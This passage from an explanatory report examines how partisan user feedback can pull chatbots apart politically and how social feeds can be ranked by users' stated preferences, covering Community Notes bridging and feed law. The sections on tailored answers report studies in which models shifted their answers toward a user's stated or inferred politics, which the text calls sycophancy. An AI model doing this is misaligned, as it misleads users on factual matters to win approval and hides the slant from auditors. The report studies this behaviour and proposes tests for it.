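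Pooling also requires someone to decide whose preferences the common target represents. Preference training on pooled choices can almost entirely remove a minority's favourite, so pooling could make two chatbots agree only because both ignore the same minority. A company can pool only the feedback it has, so if conservatives use one company's chatbot and liberals use another's, each pool is already partisan. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits across companies, but acknowledge that companies have commercial reasons to keep their data to themselves and please their existing users.

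### When sorting feeds on itself

No single experiment could follow the whole spiral, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. Most users are around −0.4 or 0.4, and the models start close to 0. Users tend to choose models near their own position. A model at position z, whose users give feedback that averages f, then moves to

$$z + 0.05\,(f - z) - 0.01\,z$$

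The second term pulls the model toward its audience, and the third pulls it back toward the centre, much as reference data would. A model to the right of centre moves further right only if f is more than 1.2 times z.

In a simplified version with two models, small changes in users' choices or the models' starting positions can determine whether the models move apart. The models start at −0.05 and 0.05, with equal numbers of users at −0.4 and 0.4. If the gap between the two groups' choices is 19.9 points, as in the later task of the human experiment, about 60 percent of right-leaning users and 40 percent of left-leaning users choose the model on the right. Its audience then averages 0.08, above the 0.06 threshold for moving outward, so the models move apart. With the 10.3-point gap from the first task, the audience averages only 0.04 and the models move back together. If the models start at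 −0.1 and 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.12, and even the larger gap is too small to push them apart.

In the full simulation too, small initial differences grow if users respond strongly to a slight political mismatch, and shrink if they don't. The human experiment is compatible with both results, because it doesn't show how large the political differences looked to participants. The main simulation sets this sensitivity near the top of the plausible range, so it shows what a spiral would look like if one began.

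In that simulation, the models' final order closely followed their random initial order, with a correlation of 0.97 between first and last positions. As in Wei and colleagues' loop, an accidental lead decided the outcome. When the researchers let users choose as before but shuffled their feedback among the models, most of the separation disappeared. Pooling and a stronger pull toward the centre also reduced the separation, but a habit of returning to the same model increased it.

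### Whether users would notice and move

Nobody has yet tested whether people would choose between the twin models based on the differences that partisan feedback created. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind test of this. Users can detect a strong enough slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), most participants correctly perceived the political lean of a chatbot built to lean left or right.

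It is less clear that people want a chatbot that shares their politics. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred such chatbots, although the chatbots left them less informed. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. In the same research, Americans who compared models released by late summer 2025 rated Grok the most left-wing, despite its association with Elon Musk. If Republicans chose Grok while its answers looked left-wing, they were probably responding to its brand.

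A model's political brand can divide users even when its answers alone do not. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew which model had written them. Reactions to fact-checks from Perplexity, another AI service, did not. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* argues that AI can get around people's tendency to avoid sources from outside their own group. AI may lose that advantage if people start to associate a chatbot with the other side.

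Models have also diverged for reasons that may have nothing to do with user feedback. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that of the mainstream chatbots it tested, only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington, while openly conservative chatbots were beginning to divide the market. By October 2026, two leading models differed widely, at least when pressed to choose. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports a test that made models name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. The researchers had to use the developers' interface because the consumer apps declined to choose. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be the companies' own decisions or their training data, but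 it shows that models already differ in ways that users could sort by if they wanted to choose one for its politics.

### One model with different answers

A single model could serve both sides by answering each user according to their politics. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training each of their three models on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party included in every example. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 percent of new questions, and Qwen to only 3 to 4 percent. The results for GPT-OSS depended on the prompt format. Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most, so models that tailor their answers more may diverge less, but three models with one run each are too few to establish that.

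Larger models already adapt in this way without special training. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 partisan survey questions. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of questions. This fell to 14 to 43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The shift to the left may have been smaller because the models seemed to treat users as left-leaning by default. When asked what answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, they chose the one favoured by Democrats 75 percent of the time.

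In ordinary use, where people rarely announce their party, the effect seems much smaller. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked their own accounts about the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers' slant without being told which had used memory. In these preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate, and both had used memory.

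The advantage of tailoring as a remedy for the spiral is that conservatives and liberals who are content with the same chatbot have less reason to leave, so its developer keeps receiving feedback from both. But tailoring can divide people as much as separate models would, and less visibly. Someone who picks a chatbot with a known political leaning has some warning about its answers. Hall, in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, sees a case for offering that choice because no single company would then dictate values to everyone, although he worries that people would hear only what they already believe. A chatbot that infers a user's politics without telling her gives her the same agreeable answers, but she didn't choose them, and an auditor who tests the chatbot from a blank account wouldn't see them.

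A voter who cares most about drug prices has good reason to want a model to focus on drug prices when it compares the candidates' records. But if she asks whether tariffs raised prices, tailoring the answer to her party would be sycophantic. User ratings won't teach a model the difference, because both kinds of tailoring can earn a thumbs up. A developer could test for sycophancy by asking the same factual questions while posing as users with different politics, and penalising any change in the substance of the answers.

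## Ranking by what users say they want

Most of the loops described so far infer what people want from what they do, but a developer can also ask them. Most people ignore the question, so a platform can't ask about every post. It can instead ask some users about a few posts and train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered.

### From a few answers to a whole feed

Facebook ranks Reels, its short videos, partly by what viewers say they want. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company picks viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts each answer to a yes or no. It then trains a small model to predict the answer from the viewer's behaviour, the video's attributes and the main ranking model's predictions.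 The small model can estimate the chance of a yes for any viewer and video, and Meta includes that estimate in the ranking score.

Survey answers are extremely rare. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video on only about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those asked respond. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

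If the engineers added those answers to the rest of the training data, clicks and viewing times would outweigh them, so they train a separate part of the model on the answers alone. The main part can use its output, but neither part can overwrite what the other has learned. Another step, adapted from the preference training of chatbots, trains the main ranking to favor videos that users called satisfying over those they didn't.

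The predictions are rough. Meta's model agrees with the viewer's answer 71.5 percent of the time, up from 59.5 percent for the rules the company used before, and it is right about 63 percent of the videos it labels a match. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) says that five of the seven platforms at the workshop mentioned earlier already used surveys of this kind, and that one reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

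Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement plus w times the predicted chance of a good survey answer. Post A is a furious argument, with predicted engagement of 0.60 and a 30 percent chance of a good answer. Post B explains what the argument is about, with predicted engagement of 0.45 and a 70 percent chance of a good answer.

| Weight on the survey, w | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
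|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |

The order reverses at w = 0.375, which is the gap in engagement (0.15) divided by the gap in survey score (0.40). Choosing w means deciding how much engagement to give up for a better answer, and that decision can't be derived from the data. Even a platform that cares only about keeping its users has trouble finding the best weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate them.

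Some systems use the survey more cautiously. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes one at Meta that changes a video's score only when the prediction is fairly confident. A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a good answer is above 0.76, and loses some fraction of the shortfall if the chance is below 0.38. Under that rule, post A would lose less than 0.08 and post B would gain nothing, so the argument would stay on top.

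### What platforms report

Three published tests compared a feed that used survey predictions with the same feed without them.

| Test | Question | Change in survey answers | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, over 10 million users | Does this match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Engagement +5.2%; retention rose, but Meta gives no figure |
| Kuaishou, two settings, 7 days | Are you satisfied with this video? | Satisfied +0.9% and +0.5%; dissatisfied −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5%; retention measure +0.04% in both |
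| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | Will you return for more posts like this? | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.03%; "not interested" clicks −2.6% |

None of these feeds lost engagement, which is evidence against the fear that asking users what they want drives them away. The better survey scores are weaker evidence, since Meta and Kuaishou tested their systems on the same survey questions they had used to train them. The effects on return visits are also tiny. An increase of 0.03 percent is about one extra session in 3,300, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the effect.

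A week or two may be too short to see the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases involving quality scores, another signal that doesn't depend on engagement. Facebook removed some of these scores, including one that demoted clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Platforms typically test a change for one to two weeks before launch, and a company relying on those tests would have made the wrong choice both times.

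The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by academics and people with industry experience, proposes that platforms continuously exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit them to an independent audit. Platforms would also disclose the data and weights used in their ranking, and the measures by which they judge the teams that build it. Those measures matter because an engineer whose bonus depends on this quarter's clicks has little reason to choose a larger w.

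The group wants platforms to aim for *long-term user value*, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) describes as serving people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences (system 2 in the two-selves model). The institute regards users' own settings as the best evidence of these preferences. Where few people use settings, a platform can rely on surveys or on predictions based on survey responses. The institute suggests checking the result with outside surveys of how many users regret the time they spend on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

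### Feeds that people design

Surveys about single posts can't capture what someone wants from a feed as a whole, such as a balance of views. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had young American adults build whole feeds by hand. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to lower-quality ones, but had not engaged with them more while scrolling.

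Twenty participants went on to an interview, where each chose one of three fictional users, a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants named the values that should guide that user's feed, then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Compared with the engagement ranking, they put more trustworthy sources at the top and had about as much political variety. Participants generally found their own feeds more satisfying.

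The comparison favoured the hand-made feeds because the engagement ranking was the same for everyone, unlike a real feed, and participants knew which feed they had made. Kim and colleagues also left out four people whose reactions matched their stated preferences, because they wanted to study people whose reactions and preferences differed. The study therefore can't show how common that difference is, or that people would prefer a hand-made feed in daily use.

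The political variety still contrasts with the Twitter audit, where users who said which tweets they wanted ended up with fewer from their political opponents. The interview participants were choosing for somebody else and thinking as designers, which may have brought out their views on what a good feed should contain. But four of the 20 built something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would, and two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable.

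*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values that psychologists use to compare cultures, such as caring, tradition and wealth. Each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's rank depends on the weighted sum of its scores. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5. A post about a millionaire's charity that scores 3 for caring and 4 for wealth gets 3 − 2 = 1. A post about a neighbour's kindness that scores 2 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 2, so it ranks higher.

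To test whether people could see the difference, the researchers collected posts from the X feeds of 141 participants. They ranked each feed's posts by one of that participant's most important values, according to a questionnaire, and showed the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's own order. Participants picked out the value-based feed in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The rate was 90 percent when the value was caring for nature, but only 47 percent when it was avoiding upsetting others.

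In a second experiment, 250 people could set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who moved more than one. When people could use all 19 sliders, the order they produced was almost unrelated to X's (an average rank correlation of 0.06). These experiments show that a feed can visibly follow people's instructions, but not that people would enjoy it more or still be using their settings after a month.

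### Approval from opposing groups

A platform can also ask users for judgements and count agreement between people who usually disagree. This approach, called *bridging*, limits what either side can promote alone, whereas pooled feedback gives the larger group more influence. The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes.

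Suppose 80 percent of raters lean left and the rest lean right. If 90 percent of left-leaning raters and 10 percent of right-leaning raters approve of a partisan note, its overall approval is 74 percent. Suppose also that 65 percent of each side approve of a second note. The partisan note ranks higher on overall approval, but if each side counts equally, its approval drops to 50 percent, below the second note's 65 percent.

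X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers their positions from their past ratings with a model in which rater u's expected rating of note n is

$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The rater's position $f_u$ and the note's position $f_n$ have the same sign when they are on the same side, so their product accounts for partisan approval. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness, and X classes a note as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. If only one side likes a note, the product accounts for most of the approval, and $i_n$ stays low.

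X switched from majority voting to this rule on February 28, 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent. The same pattern appeared among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers alone don't explain it. The study had no comparison group, however, and other changes at the platform could have contributed. Independent evaluators rated a sample of the later notes higher on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

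Requiring agreement also reduces the number of notes that appear and delays them. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13 percent of posts with a proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving at that rate, about 95 percent of all reposts happen before the average note appears.

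A note that appears in time may help considerably, but the evidence is mixed. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduced the further growth of reposts by 55 percent for right-leaning posts and 42 percent for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team first found a 61 percent reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with them.

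The strongest field evidence for feeds is the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, because it assigned people to rankings at random. One of its five alternatives replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. On its own, this ranking had no statistically significant effect on polarization, although the estimated effect was a reduction, and the 1,433 people who had it spent less time on X. Two other rankings did have significant effects, one that added credible news and one that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones. The cross-party ranking used a model's predictions of what each side would like, so the experiment provides little evidence about a feed based on real approval from both.

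Bridging also has the weakness, described in *Community Notes* (2025), that it favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect claims that are plainly false but contentious. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose among posts about a dispute, but a poor test of which side is right.

### Problems with asking

The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, much as engineers correct for exposure bias. *USM* (2024) describes a deployed model that predicts who will submit a survey and makes a similar adjustment. These adjustments work only for differences the platform has recorded. If people who are unhappy with their feed skip the question, and nothing else in their records sets them apart, the survey will overstate satisfaction.

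Even fewer people use controls. At most of the workshop's platforms, fewer than 10 percent of users adjusted anything beyond whom they follow. Internal Meta documents show that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Making controls more prominent also increases their use, by as much as tenfold on one platform.

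Controls may also do less than people expect. The "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons described in Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) change the ranking only temporarily. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that responds more directly, by showing users an editable list of their inferred interests. When users declared a new interest, a matching video arrived the same day in about 80 percent of cases. Of the inferred interests users rejected, 41 percent came from videos they had watched without being interested in the subject, a kind of mistake that can't be detected from behaviour alone.

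Rare signals can still benefit people who never send them. Facebook trained a model to predict who would dismiss a post with the small "x" in its corner. When it used the predictions in ranking, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 percent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent. But organised groups can use the same buttons against their opponents, so some platforms limit how much influence one person's reports can have.

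People may also say they want what they think they ought to want. Asking about a video someone has just watched reduces this problem, because she is judging an experience rather than an ideal. Keeping engagement in the ranking score also helps. But neither step removes prejudices that people still hold after reflection. For example, a user may sincerely not want to hear from the other political party.

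The wording of a question also affects the answers. Workshop participants often got significantly different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry and when they asked whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A score based on users' answers may therefore partly reflect what the company already wanted to remove.

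When companies rank by survey answers, the survey score becomes a new target, and they choose which score to use. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how well the answers predicted whether a user would come back the next day. Without a survey, their model was right 78 percent of the time. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time or matched her interests didn't improve its accuracy. Asking how likely she was to return for similar posts raised it to 83 percent, and Meta's researchers built their ranking on that question.

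Selecting survey questions by retention brings back the problem that surveys were supposed to solve, because people also return out of habit. A company that does this will discard the questions that could reveal when users think their time was wasted. However, reports of bad content and "not interested" clicks both fell, so the new ranking didn't simply find more compulsive videos. The researchers also acknowledge that next-day visits don't establish long-term value. A platform could guard against the problem by training on one question and judging the results by another, such as whether users later regret the time they spent.

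### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly let users opt out of personalised ranking rather than given them a right to a better kind. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. A chronological feed of the accounts a user follows would qualify, but a feed that predicts her survey answers wouldn't, because EU law counts the automated prediction of someone's preferences as profiling.

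In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds based on a minor's personal data unless a parent consents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counted more than 75 state bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. By March 2025 more than a dozen had become law, and many of those faced court challenges.

An option and a default are likely to have very different effects. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of its algorithmic feed, so the European rule may change little for most people. Defaults for minors could reach far more users, but a chronological feed isn't clearly better for them. When Facebook and Instagram switched adults to one in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent and 20 percent,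 respectively. These experiments don't show how teenagers would fare. Chronological order also gives more exposure to accounts that post constantly.

The institute's experts therefore oppose a simple choice between engagement ranking and date order. They want every platform to offer a feed optimised for long-term user value and to make it the default for minors. A platform that knows too little about what serves a minor in the long run would have to show a non-personalised feed, which would give it a commercial reason to learn more.
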